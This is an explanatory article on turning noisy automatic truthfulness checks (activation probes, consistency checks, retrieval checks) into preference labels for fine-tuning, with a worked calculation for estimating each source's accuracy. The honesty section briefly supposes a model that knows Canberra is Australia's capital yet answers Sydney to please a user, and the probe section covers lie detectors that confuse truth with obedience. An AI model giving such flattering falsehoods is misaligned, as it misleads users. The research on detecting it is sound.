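# Combining noisy automatic truthfulness signals into reliable preference labels

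## Why make preference labels from several automatic signals?

After a large language model's initial training on a large body of text, developers usually adjust it with preference data. They collect two responses to the same prompt, record which one is better, and train the model to write more like the better one. When "better" means "more truthful", someone has to check the facts in both responses, which is slow. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work in which professional fact-checkers needed about nine minutes to check one machine-written biography, and checking 505 biographies cost about $2,000. Software can check facts for much less money, but it also makes mistakes. One remedy is to run several imperfect checks of different kinds and combine their verdicts statistically. Each check is a source, and its verdict on one item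 is a vote.

### How a preference pair trains a model

A preference pair consists of a prompt x, two responses to it, and a label saying which response is preferred. Most training methods read the label through the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. It assigns each response a hidden score r, the reward, and makes the chance that A beats B depend on the gap between the two rewards:

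P(A ≻ B | x) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a chance of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to both rewards doesn't change the chance. A label therefore records only which of two responses ranked higher, not whether either is truthful. If A contains four false statements and B contains five, the label favors A, and training raises A's reward despite its four false statements.

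The older way to use such pairs is to train a reward model first. *RewardBench* (2024), a benchmark for these models, describes how developers fit a classifier to the labels using the formula above, which then gives a single score to any response, including those outside its training data. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the model being trained, called the policy, so that its responses score highly. Developers normally add a penalty for drifting far from the starting model, because a policy trained only to maximise the score tends to exploit quirks in the scoring.

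Rafael Rafailov and colleagues removed the separate reward model in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), usually shortened to DPO. They showed that the policy's own probabilities can play the part of the reward:

r̂(x, y) = β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives to response y, π_ref is the same probability under a fixed reference model, usually the starting model, and β sets how tightly training ties the two together. Put into the Bradley–Terry formula, this gives a loss for each pair:

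loss = −log σ( r̂(x, chosen) − r̂(x, rejected) )

Lowering the loss makes the chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one, whether or not the label is correct. At the start of training, when both rewards are zero, a wrong label produces a gradient exactly as large as the correct label would, but in the opposite direction.

Original DPO is offline, meaning the responses and labels exist before training begins. In on-policy training, the policy writes fresh responses as it learns, and a reward model or checker scores them immediately. A common version, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several responses to one prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared these methods on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark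 where a stronger model judges answers to everyday instructions, the win rate was 53.2% after offline DPO, 75.2% after GRPO, and 83.1% after a version of DPO that drew fresh responses at every step. Fresh responses evidently mattered more than the choice of loss function.

The gap looks smaller for factual accuracy. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) measured factual precision, the share of a response's claims that a search-based checker supports. The starting model scored 45.0%, compared with 67.8% after offline DPO and 69.7% after GRPO with a reward for precision alone. General quality fell in both cases. A judge preferred the DPO model's answers to the starting model's only 37.8% of the time, and the GRPO model's only 43.5%. Adding a relevance reward to GRPO raised its win rate to 54.4%, with precision at 68.1%. The need for this reward had appeared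 early, when one trained model, asked who Leon Wildes is, replied that he is an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. On-policy training also requires checking every new response, and the standard checker took about two minutes for each until Chen and colleagues cut this to under five seconds. With offline pairs, labels can come from slower sources and from more of them.

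### Factuality and honesty

Factuality concerns whether a statement is true, regardless of what the model believes. Honesty concerns whether the model states what it believes. A model's "belief" here is just the answer it gives consistently, whether asked directly or in related contexts. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measures honesty by comparing a model's statement with its belief, and accuracy by comparing its belief with the facts.

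A model might answer that Sydney is the capital of Australia because it consistently holds that belief, or it might hold the correct belief, Canberra, and answer Sydney to please a user. Both answers are wrong, but only the second is dishonest. The two responses can be identical word for word, so no label based on the text alone can distinguish them.

A label for honesty would require a separate measurement of what the model believes. Researchers can sometimes get one from the model's internal activity. Where they cannot, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls the concept of honesty "operationally undefined". In practice, preference labels therefore target factuality, and "more truthful" below means more factual. However, probes, which read the model's internal activity, and consistency checks, which compare its repeated answers, are closer to measuring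 belief than fact. Using them to judge factuality assumes that most of what the model believes is true.

### Human preferences as a guide to facts

Preference labels traditionally come from people, who overlook some factual errors, and even the errors they spot have little effect on ratings of overall quality. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowdworkers mark ten kinds of error in model outputs while another group rated the same outputs for overall quality. Refusals lowered the ratings most, and factual errors lowered them far less. In a second experiment, hidden instructions made the models write either assertively or cautiously. Crowdworkers missed factual errors that the researchers had marked in their own careful annotations, and missed more of them in assertive text. Assertiveness also correlated with the quality ratings,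 at 0.68, though good answers may simply seem more assertive.

This is probably because style is visible at a glance, while finding one false statement among thirty true ones takes work. Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* by planting factual errors in one of two long responses. Non-expert annotators called 18% of the pairs ties and picked the response without planted errors in 76.83% of the rest. A GPT-4o judge with a minimal instruction scored 63%, and 81% when it could check claims by web search. With a more elaborate instruction, the judge scored 78% without search, so the search tool itself added little there. On this task, human annotators performed about as well as a decent automatic source but cost much more.

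Labels that reward style can make a model less accurate. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) tested standard DPO on seven open models, using general preference data labeled by people and model judges. The hallucination rate, meaning the share of answers with noticeable factual errors, rose in five models and fell in two. Qwen2-7B's rate rose from 18.2% to 23.8%. The researchers then swapped the label wherever the preferred response was hallucinated and the rejected one was factual. With that change and the same loss, the rate was lower than under standard DPO in all five models tested, and Qwen2-7B's was 17.6%. This is good evidence that the original labels caused much of the increase, but GPT-4o-mini supplied both the factuality labels and the final scores, so part of the gain may be closer agreement with that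 judge's errors.

*FLAME* (2024) also reports that conventional alignment training often leads models to make more false statements. It traces part of this effect to training on facts that are new to the model, a cause that better preference labels will not remove.

A more radical complaint about human labels is that many of them record no preference at all. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that dropping the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. They argue that researchers should establish whether responses are preferences before asking how to combine them. Judgements of harm depend on values, but most factual questions have a right answer whether or not any annotator knows it. Statistical methods for combining votes depend on there being such a true label, even though nobody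 has observed it.

### From one signal to several

In work first released in 2023, Tian and Mitchell's group replaced human preference labels with computed ones. They sampled several responses to each prompt, scored each response for truthfulness, and marked the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. Ten responses make 45 pairs, so their 288 training prompts for biographies yielded nearly 13,000 pairs before removing ties. They then trained the model on these pairs with DPO.

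"Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality" tested two kinds of score separately. The first came from FactScore, a retrieval method that splits a response into single claims and reports the share that Wikipedia supports. The second used no documents. It turned each claim into a question, sampled 20 answers from a model, and used the agreement among them as a measure of confidence. In biographies by a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model, 68.7% of stated facts were correct after ordinary fine-tuning on example responses. Training on preference labels from retrieval raised this to 88.0%, and training on labels from confidence raised it to between 78.3% and 79.7%, depending on the variant. For answers to medical questions, the figures were 62.7% after ordinary fine-tuning, 80.9% with retrieval labels, and about 71% with confidence labels.

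The comparison is somewhat biased towards retrieval, since FactScore also did the final scoring. The confidence-trained models' biographies contained fewer errors but also fewer correct facts, averaging 11.7 to 12.7 against 13.5 after ordinary fine-tuning. Still, Tian and colleagues showed that a cheap, fallible signal can replace human fact-checking. But each of their models learned from a single signal, so nothing in the procedure could catch that signal's mistakes. The retrieval signal penalised true claims that were missing from the Wikipedia article, and the confidence signal rewarded false claims that the model repeated consistently.

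Combining signals is attractive because different checks miss different errors. Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026) start from this observation in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*. A score of 0.7 on one metric does not mean the same as 0.7 on another, so averaging raw scores requires hand-tuned weights. They instead convert each metric's scores for a pair of summaries into a vote, +1 if the first summary scores higher and −1 if it scores lower, so that all the metrics share a scale.

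Weak supervision is a general method for combining such votes. *Language Models in the Loop* (Smith, Fries and colleagues, 2022) describes its usual form. Several noisy labelling rules each vote on an unlabelled item or abstain. A rule for spotting spam comments, for instance, might vote "spam" if the comment tells the reader to do something and otherwise abstain. A statistical model, called the label model, then uses the pattern of agreement and conflict to estimate how reliable each rule is and what each item's true label probably is, with few or no true labels. Finally, developers train an ordinary model on the inferred labels. The idea generalises a method that Dawid and Skene devised for combining the answers of several human annotators. For truthfulness, the rules are probes, consistency checks and retrieval checks, and the model trained at the end is a reward model or the policy itself.

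### A running example

Suppose a developer has thousands of response pairs and decides by coin toss which response in each pair to call A and which B. Let Y = +1 if A is the more truthful and Y = −1 if B is, leaving ties aside. Nobody has observed Y. Three sources vote +1 or −1 on every pair, with no abstentions:

| Source | Vote | What it examines | Correct votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | λ₁ | the model's internal activity | 80% |
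| Consistency check | λ₂ | agreement among repeated answers | 70% |
| Retrieval check | λ₃ | documents found by search | 85% |

The percentages are invented, and the developer does not know them. The label model has to estimate them from the votes.

A single percentage can hide two different error rates. A source's sensitivity is the share of pairs with Y = +1 on which it votes +1, and its specificity is the share of pairs with Y = −1 on which it votes −1. A useless source that always votes for A has a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero. If a source scores each response separately and compares the scores, swapping A and B reverses its vote. Its sensitivity and specificity are then equal, because a coin toss decides which response is A. The probe in the example has 80% for both. The two rates can differ for a language-model judge that reads the responses side by side, since it may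 favour whichever comes first. They can also differ when a source judges single claims instead of pairs. Sensitivity is then the share of true claims that it accepts, and specificity is the share of false claims that it rejects, so a lenient checker can have high sensitivity but low specificity.

The simplest label models also assume conditional independence, which means that once Y is fixed, one source's error carries no information about another's:

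P(λ₁, λ₂, λ₃ | Y) = P(λ₁ | Y) · P(λ₂ | Y) · P(λ₃ | Y)

Among pairs where A is more truthful, the retrieval check is wrong 15% of the time. Under conditional independence, it is also wrong on 15% of the pairs in that group where the probe is wrong. The assumption concerns the sources' errors. Across the whole collection, the votes of all three sources will still agree more often than chance because they all track Y. Smith and colleagues note that the assumption often works well in practice, but that automatic rules may share biases more systematically than human annotators do. For example, if the model learned a popular misconception from the web during training and the retrieved pages repeat it, the probe and the retrieval check both vote for the wrong response.

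## What do probes, consistency checks and retrieval measure, and where does each fail?

Each of the three sources in the running example measures a property that usually goes along with truth, rather than truth itself. It errs on the items that have one without the other.

A source votes on a pair by scoring both responses and favouring the one with the higher score. It abstains if the scores tie or, when developers set a minimum gap, if the difference is smaller than that gap.

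Researchers usually report the quality of such scores as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen true response scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, counting a tie as half. A perfect source has an AUROC of 1, chance level is 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means that the source tends to score false responses higher. A source with an AUROC of 0.80 would therefore rank 80% of these random pairs correctly. In real preference pairs, both responses answer the same prompt and both may be partly false, which often makes them harder to rank.

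### Probes

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, often several thousand of them. This list is the token's activation, or hidden state. A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as input. In the simplest design, a developer runs a response through the model, takes the activation h of the last token at one layer, usually somewhere in the middle, and computes

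score = σ(w · h + b)

where w is a list of weights, b is a constant, and σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry formula. This is a linear probe. The weights pick out one direction among the activations, and the score depends only on how far the response lies along it.

The last token may carry little trace of a false date forty words earlier. Some developers therefore average the activations over the whole response. Others use an attention readout, which learns how much each token should count:

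h̄ = Σₜ aₜ hₜ, where aₜ = exp(q · hₜ) / Σₛ exp(q · hₛ)

Here q is another list of learned weights, and h̄ replaces h in the formula for the score. An attention readout can pick out the few tokens that matter, but it has more weights to fit and so needs more data.

Most probes learn their weights from labelled examples. A typical training set contains simple statements about the locations of cities or the meanings of Spanish words, half of them false. These labels are easy to produce because they come from lookup tables. A developer who then uses the probe on an essay about kidney disease is assuming that the direction separating true from false statements about cities also separates true from false claims in the essay, which may not hold.

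Contrast-consistent search, or CCS, which Collin Burns and colleagues presented in 2023, fits a probe without truth labels. The developer writes two versions of each item that cannot both be true, for example a question followed by "Yes" and the same question followed by "No". Let p₀ and p₁ be the probabilities of truth that the probe assigns to the two versions. Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, a benchmark of detection methods, give the loss as

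L = E[ min(p₀, p₁)² ] + E[ (p₀ − (1 − p₁))² ]

where E is the average over items. The right-hand term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its opposite. On its own, it would allow a useless probe that always outputs 0.5. The left-hand term prevents this by pushing one of the probabilities towards zero. Outputs of 0.5 and 0.5 give a loss of 0.25, outputs of 0.9 and 0.9 give 1.45, and outputs of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.01.

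Outputs of 0.1 and 0.9 also give a loss of 0.01, so the loss cannot determine which end of the scale means "true". Li and colleagues used labelled examples to decide this, though a handful would often be enough. More seriously, nothing in the loss refers to truth, so any property that holds for exactly one version of each item, such as "most people would agree with this", will satisfy it.

Even a well-fitted probe can only use what the model represents. If the model has wrongly learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia, its activations for that sentence will probably resemble those for a true sentence, and the probe will score it highly. A probe can also learn to detect another feature that correlated with truth in its training set.

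*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, September 2026) made it clearer how often this happens. The researchers had three models answer factual questions twice, once as an ordinary assistant and once in the role of someone with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. The 15 roles, with about 100 questions each, yielded 8,916 responses. They kept only questions that the models ordinarily answered correctly, so every false answer contradicted the model's usual belief. They then tested existing linear probes, which differed mainly in their training data.

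The probes first scored each answer after the prompt that had produced it. Most reached an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.94, but a probe could do this by detecting the role-play prompt alone. To rule that out, the researchers placed both the true and the false answer after the same role-play prompt. They also tested truth against obedience by asking the model for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets. The probe then compared "(13)", which is correct but in the wrong format, with "[11]", which is wrong but in the right format. The table shows some of the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B.

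| Probe's training data | Each answer after its own prompt | Both answers after the same prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Facts after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| The model's reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
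| New probe: statements, plus questions with orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The middle column matters most for preference labels, since both responses in a pair follow the same prompt. Two of the older probes performed very poorly there, and the prompts in their training data had revealed the label. The two that performed well were trained on true and false text that followed the same kind of prompt. The last column is worrying for all four probes. If one response in a pair is accurate and the other follows the user's instructions more closely, they will tend to score the second one higher.

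von Klinski and colleagues built the new probe's training set to separate truth from obedience, so its perfect score in the last column is no surprise. Its 0.976 in the middle column is better evidence, because the training set contained none of these roles. Still, other confusions probably remain. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on obedience and on the study's two similar tests, yet scored only 0.171 when both answers followed the same role-play prompt. The study also says little about false beliefs, because the researchers had removed the questions that the models ordinarily got wrong.

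### Consistency checks

A consistency check measures how far several responses to the same prompt agree. The developer samples the responses with some randomness in the choice of words, and needs no access to the model's activations. The idea is that the model will keep giving the same answer if it has learned the fact, and will give different answers if it is guessing.

SelfCheckGPT, from 2023, compares one main response with the samples sentence by sentence. In Li and colleagues' version, a small language model trained to recognise contradictions takes each sentence of the main response together with each of five samples, and estimates the probability that the sample contradicts the sentence. Averaging over the samples gives a score for each sentence, and the highest sentence score becomes the score for the whole response:

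risk = maxⱼ (1/K) Σₖ P(sample k contradicts sentence j)

Suppose a biography gives a birth year of 1931, and three of the five samples agree while two give other years. The contradiction probabilities might be 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.95 and 0.95, which average 0.41. If every other sentence scores lower, the risk for the biography is 0.41, because it is the maximum over sentences. The maximum is sensitive to a single doubtful sentence, but a response with ten doubtful sentences may score no worse than a response with one. An average over sentences would often be more useful for ranking two long responses.

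Semantic entropy groups the samples by meaning. Two samples go into the same group if each implies the other, so "Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra" count as one answer. If group c holds a share p_c of the samples, then

H = −Σ_c p_c log p_c

Suppose a model answers Canberra in three of five samples, Sydney in one and Melbourne in one. The shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and with natural logarithms the entropy is 0.31 + 0.32 + 0.32 = 0.95. The entropy can range from 0, when all five answers match, to log 5 (about 1.61), when all five differ. If the model's probabilities are available, developers can weight each sample by its likelihood instead of counting all samples equally.

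This formula gives one entropy value per prompt, so responses A and B to the same prompt receive the same value and the source always abstains from choosing between them. For short answers, a developer can instead score each response by the share of sampled answers in its group. A response naming Canberra then scores 0.6, a response naming Sydney scores 0.2, and the vote goes to Canberra. Long responses need a separate measurement for each claim, like the confidence score that Tian and colleagues used.

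*Consistency Is the Key* (Gupta, Panicker and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent method that avoids much of the sampling. The method picks out the names, dates and numbers in a response and generates one question for each. A model answers each question once, with little randomness, and a language-model judge compares the answer with the original text. In the paper's example, a response says that Argentina won the World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2006. Asked only for the years, the model answers 1978, 1986 and 2022, which exposes the error. The method also rejects facts that pass this comparison if the model seems unsure, meaning that its top five candidates for the next token have nearly equal probabilities. Compared with a version of SelfCheckGPT that uses a language model as judge, the method did better in three of eight settings, worse in four, and equally well in one. Its main advantage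 is fewer calls to the model.

Consistency checks fail when a model makes the same mistake every time. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, drew 15 samples for each question from two sets of trivia and science questions. They called a wrong answer self-consistent if every sample repeated it. Across four models, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent errors, no better than guessing, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 on other errors. This is almost true by definition, since entropy is near zero when every sample gives the same answer. In model families ranging from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly, so a consistency check would miss a larger share of the larger models' errors.

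Probes also had trouble with self-consistent errors, though less. When trained and tested on the same dataset, Tan and colleagues' probes scored 0.86–0.96 on inconsistent errors and 0.75–0.86 on self-consistent ones. When the probes were trained on one dataset and tested on the other, the range for self-consistent errors fell to 0.69–0.79. The researchers got better results by running each response through a second model and adding a probe on that model's activations. For Qwen2.5-14B on trivia questions, this raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.85 to 0.93. The second model helped because models often differ in which errors they make consistently. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error as Qwen2.5-14B on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen's error was self-consistent.

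A consistency check can also reject correct answers because the samples vary. In *Do I Really Know?*, Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026) had models decline to answer trivia questions whenever their samples disagreed. Gemma-2-9B's wrong answers fell from 22.0% of questions to 11.3%, while its correct answers fell only from 77.0% to 74.0%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the same rule cut wrong answers from 14.8% to 2.1% but correct answers from 79.9% to 58.4%. Qwen2.5-3B lost nearly three quarters of its correct answers. How well disagreement predicts a wrong answer therefore depends on the model, and a threshold that suits one model may be useless for another. Comparing two responses to the same prompt reduces this problem, because the check's vote only needs to rank them.

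Longer answers leave more room for harmless variation. In *RAGTruth*, a collection of answers that models wrote from supplied web passages, SelfCheckGPT flagged 94% of the responses that human annotators had marked as hallucinated, but only 21% of its flags were correct, according to *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026). On *HaluEval*, where a model had written wrong answers on request, SelfCheckGPT flagged 85% of the wrong answers, and 89% of its flags were correct. Tests with deliberately written errors are common because they need no annotators, but they can make a signal look much better than it will be on a model's natural mistakes.

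### Retrieval checks

A retrieval check compares a response with documents from outside the model. FactScore, the Wikipedia-based check that Tian and colleagues used, set the pattern in 2023. In 2024, SAFE replaced Wikipedia with web search. Most current systems still follow the same steps:

1. Split the response into claims, leaving out opinions and advice. Rewrite each claim so that it makes sense alone, for instance by replacing "she" with a name.
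2. Search for each claim and collect the most relevant passages.
3. Have a language model judge whether the passages support the claim, contradict it, or leave it open.
4. Divide the number of supported claims by the total to get the response's factual precision.

The splitting step can change what the response said. *ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes two common faults: claims that are too small to check sensibly, and claims whose meaning drifts from the original. For instance, "some historians believe that the letter was forged" may become "the letter was forged". *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) gives "2025 is a date" as an example of a fragment not worth checking. Redundant claims also distort the average, because a true sentence split into three overlapping claims counts three times.

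These faults may be rare when a strong model splits responses into claims. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers checked 410 claims from 15 responses by hand. They found one that misstated the response and 13 that made no sense without their context. The responses covered mostly biographies, science and geography, where sentences tend to be easy to split.

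ElementCheck, from August 2026, avoids splitting sentences where it can. It maps which names and things each sentence connects. If they form a single compact cluster, a language model judges the whole sentence against ten search results. Otherwise, the model judges each connection separately, with the full sentence as context, and the system runs a new search for any connection that the first results did not settle. Wang and colleagues tested it on 5,020 sentences from 380 responses and on two specialist benchmarks. It verified facts more accurately than earlier pipelines, whichever of the five language models they used as judge.

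Splitting text into claims more accurately does not help if the search finds nothing or finds an inaccurate page. Support from a document is evidence of truth only as far as the document is reliable. Counting claims that the search cannot settle as false penalises true but obscure statements, while leaving them out of the average rewards a model for inventing details that nobody has written about.

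The judge also makes mistakes when it has the right document. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues built a benchmark, TRIVIA+, in which every question comes with a reference text, with a median length of 2,800 characters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, used as the judge, was right 74.9% of the time about whether a response was faithful to the text. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of flags that are right, fell from 0.71 for texts under 1,000 characters to 0.62 for those over 5,000. That model dates from 2024, and current ones probably do better. People found the task hard too, and individual annotators were right about 77% of the time after two rounds of training.

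Judge errors distort the vote more when the two responses are closer in accuracy. Suppose each response contains 30 claims, and the judge gets each claim right 90% of the time, independently of the others. If A has 27 true claims and B has 24, A wins the vote about 79% of the time and B about 11%, and the rest are ties. If A has 27 and B has 26, A wins only about 55% of the time and B about 29%. Averaging over many claims cancels much of the noise when one response is clearly better. When the responses are this close, about a third of the votes cast are wrong, so it is useful to require a minimum gap before casting a vote.

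Factual precision also favours short, cautious responses. A response with three safe, supported claims scores 100%. A response with 30 claims, 27 of them supported, scores 90% and ranks lower, despite having nine times as many supported claims. One correction sets a target number of supported claims K, gives each response a recall of min(supported / K, 1), and combines this with precision in an F1 score. With K = 20, the short response scores 0.26 and the long one 0.95. The choice of K determines how much the score rewards length, and it can't be made on factual grounds alone.

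*Baichuan-M3* (2026) describes a medical model whose developers checked its claims against clinical guidelines and similar sources during training. One training step could produce thousands of claims, too many to search for individually. The developers trained a small 8-billion-parameter model to split responses into claims, and they reused stored verdicts for claims with the same or nearly the same meaning. Eventually about 80% of claims matched a stored verdict, which cut outside searches by about 85%. However, the system can mistakenly match two claims that differ only in the dose of a drug, so one may receive the other's verdict.

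### Measured accuracy and cost

*OpenHalDet*, from June 2026, is the best recent comparison of probes and consistency checks. Li and colleagues ran 16 detection methods on 17 datasets with four models, using the same responses and labels throughout. GPT-4o-mini labelled each response by comparing it with reference answers. The table gives the average AUROC over eight question-answering datasets. SAPLMA is a probe that trains a small neural network, instead of the linear formula, on labelled responses. Perplexity, a baseline, measures how improbable a response is under the model that generated it.

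| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA (supervised probe) | 0.810 | 0.760 | 0.809 | 0.740 |
| CCS (unsupervised probe) | 0.555 | 0.538 | 0.582 | 0.617 |
| SelfCheckGPT (contradiction version) | 0.737 | 0.698 | 0.626 | 0.629 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.625 | 0.660 | 0.590 | 0.587 |
| Perplexity | 0.760 | 0.712 | 0.666 | 0.672 |

The supervised probe did best on all four models, but it was trained on labelled data from 60% of each dataset, an advantage that a developer without labels would lack. CCS, which used labels only to tell which end of its scale meant "true", did little better than chance. Perplexity beat both consistency checks on every model, with a fraction of the computation. Semantic entropy may perform better than these figures suggest, since Li and colleagues used five samples and had to compare meanings with a substitute model.

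Weak results in this benchmark also look slightly better than they should. Li and colleagues chose the direction of each score using the test data, so a method that scored falsehoods above truths would appear to do the opposite. A reversal like the one von Klinski and colleagues found would therefore not show up in this benchmark.

Accuracy varied as much between tasks as between methods. On Llama-3.1-8B, SAPLMA scored 0.93 at spotting faulty calls to software tools and 0.67 at spotting errors in news summaries. Scores also differed between TriviaQA, which contains ordinary trivia, and TruthfulQA, which contains questions that many people answer with a popular misconception. SelfCheckGPT fell from 0.92 on TriviaQA to 0.67 on TruthfulQA, SAPLMA from 0.92 to 0.77, and semantic entropy from 0.71 to 0.55. TruthfulQA had only about 150 test answers, so its scores are uncertain by roughly 0.08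 either way, but all three drops are larger than that. The drops fit the expectation that models repeat misconceptions consistently.

Llama 3.3 70B, the largest model in the benchmark, showed no general improvement. On TriviaQA, SAPLMA scored 0.87, SelfCheckGPT 0.72 and semantic entropy 0.70. All these models are small or old compared with the leading systems of late 2026, so a developer working with a current model would need to measure the sources again on that model.

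*OpenHalDet* includes no method that searches for documents, so retrieval has no directly comparable figure. The closest comes from Findeis and colleagues, whose judge scored 81% with web search on pairs with planted errors. That score does not show that retrieval is better than a supervised probe, because the pairs came from a different task and planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones.

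The methods differ more clearly in running time. For 100 responses from Llama-3.2-3B on one GPU, SAPLMA took 4.6 seconds, including training, and CCS took 18.7 seconds. SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy each took more than seven minutes, nearly all of it spent generating five extra samples per response. Several consistency checks can share one set of samples, so a second check adds little time. Retrieval time depends on the number of claims, since each needs at least one search and one judgement.

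Alansari and Luqman (2025) survey detection methods in *Large Language Models Hallucination*. They conclude that no single approach works well in all circumstances and recommend combining approaches with different weaknesses. The table below lists those weaknesses. The times in it are for 100 responses in Li and colleagues' test, except the retrieval times, which are for one response in the system that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues sped up.

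| Source | What it sees | What it cannot see | Cost | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised probe | Activations that resemble those of true training examples | Facts the model has wrong | About 5 seconds, plus labelled examples and access to the model's internals | Votes for the more obedient response |
| CCS probe | A property that differs between a statement and its opposite | Whether that property is truth | About 19 seconds, plus access to the model's internals | Finds some other property and votes almost at random |
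| SelfCheckGPT | Contradictions between a response and other samples | Errors that every sample repeats | About 7 minutes | Penalises harmless variation in long responses |
| Semantic entropy | The spread of meanings among samples | Errors that every sample repeats, and any difference between two responses to one prompt unless adapted | About 7 minutes | Passes a popular misconception |
| Retrieval check | Support for each claim in documents | Facts that nobody has written down, and errors in the documents | From under 5 seconds to 2 minutes per response | Prefers a short, safe response to a fuller one |

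## How can a source's accuracy be estimated without true labels?

Since accuracy varies so much between tasks and models, a developer has to measure each source on the response pairs at hand. Checking a large sample by hand is expensive, but the developer can instead estimate accuracy from the sources' votes. Accurate sources agree with each other more often than inaccurate ones, and with three or more sources, the agreement rates are usually enough to work out each one's accuracy.

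### The triplet calculation

In the running example, the product of the probe's vote and the true label, λ₁Y, is +1 when the probe is right and −1 when it is wrong. The probe is right 80% of the time, so over many pairs the product averages 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60. For a source with accuracy a, the average is 2a − 1. If the source is equally accurate on both classes, as the three in the example are, this average equals Youden's J, the source's true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate. J is 1 for a perfect source, 0 for a coin toss, and −1 for a source that is always wrong.

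The developer cannot compute λ₁Y, because nobody has observed Y. But anyone can compute λ₁λ₂, which is +1 when the probe and the consistency check agree and −1 when they disagree. Since Y² = 1,

λ₁λ₂ = (λ₁Y)(λ₂Y)

If the two sources err independently, the average of this product is the product of the two averages:

E[λ₁λ₂] = J₁J₂ = (2a₁ − 1)(2a₂ − 1)

The three sources in the example therefore produce these figures, all of which the developer can count:

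| Two sources | Agree on | Mean product of votes |
|---|---|---|
| Probe and consistency check | 62% of pairs | 0.24 |
| Probe and retrieval check | 71% of pairs | 0.42 |
| Consistency check and retrieval check | 64% of pairs | 0.28 |

There are now three equations in three unknowns. Multiplying the two products that involve the probe and dividing by the one that does not leaves only the probe's J:

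J₁² = (J₁J₂)(J₁J₃) / (J₂J₃) = 0.24 × 0.42 / 0.28 = 0.36

So J₁ is 0.6, and the probe's accuracy is (1 + 0.6) / 2 = 80%. The same calculation gives J₂² = 0.24 × 0.28 / 0.42 = 0.16 for the consistency check, which is an accuracy of 70%, and J₃² = 0.42 × 0.28 / 0.24 = 0.49 for the retrieval check, which is an accuracy of 85%. These match the accuracies assumed in the example, which the developer did not know.

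*Fast and Three-rious* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduced FlyingSquid, a weak-supervision system built on this triplet method. Crowdsourcing researchers had published an equivalent calculation in 2013. Because the method needs only a few averages and a square root, FlyingSquid estimated its parameters about 170 times faster, on average across three standard datasets, than an older system that fits them by gradual adjustment. Classifiers trained on FlyingSquid's labels were also slightly more accurate.

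### Conditions for a unique answer

If the developer drops the retrieval check, only one agreement rate remains, 62%, which gives one equation, J₁J₂ = 0.24. Accuracies of 80% and 70% satisfy it, but so do 65% and 90%, or 62% and 100%. Collecting more pairs would measure the 62% more precisely without ruling out any of these.

A developer can estimate a source's J without other sources when one class is more common than the other and the source has the same error rate on both. The source's average vote is then J × E[Y], where E[Y] is the average true label. For example, if 80% of single responses are true, E[Y] is 0.6, so a source whose votes average 0.36 has a J of 0.6. Fu and colleagues use this method when they have too few independent sources, but warn that it becomes very inaccurate as E[Y] approaches zero. In randomly ordered pairs E[Y] is exactly zero, so the method doesn't work for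 them.

The three sources must also err independently. Two probes that read the same activations count as one source for this purpose, so adding a retrieval check gives only two. With exactly three sources, a violation is hard to detect because three equations in three unknowns usually have a solution even when the errors are dependent. A fourth source adds three new products but only one new unknown. The developer can then estimate the probe's accuracy from three different triplets, and a large disagreement among the estimates suggests that the errors are not independent.

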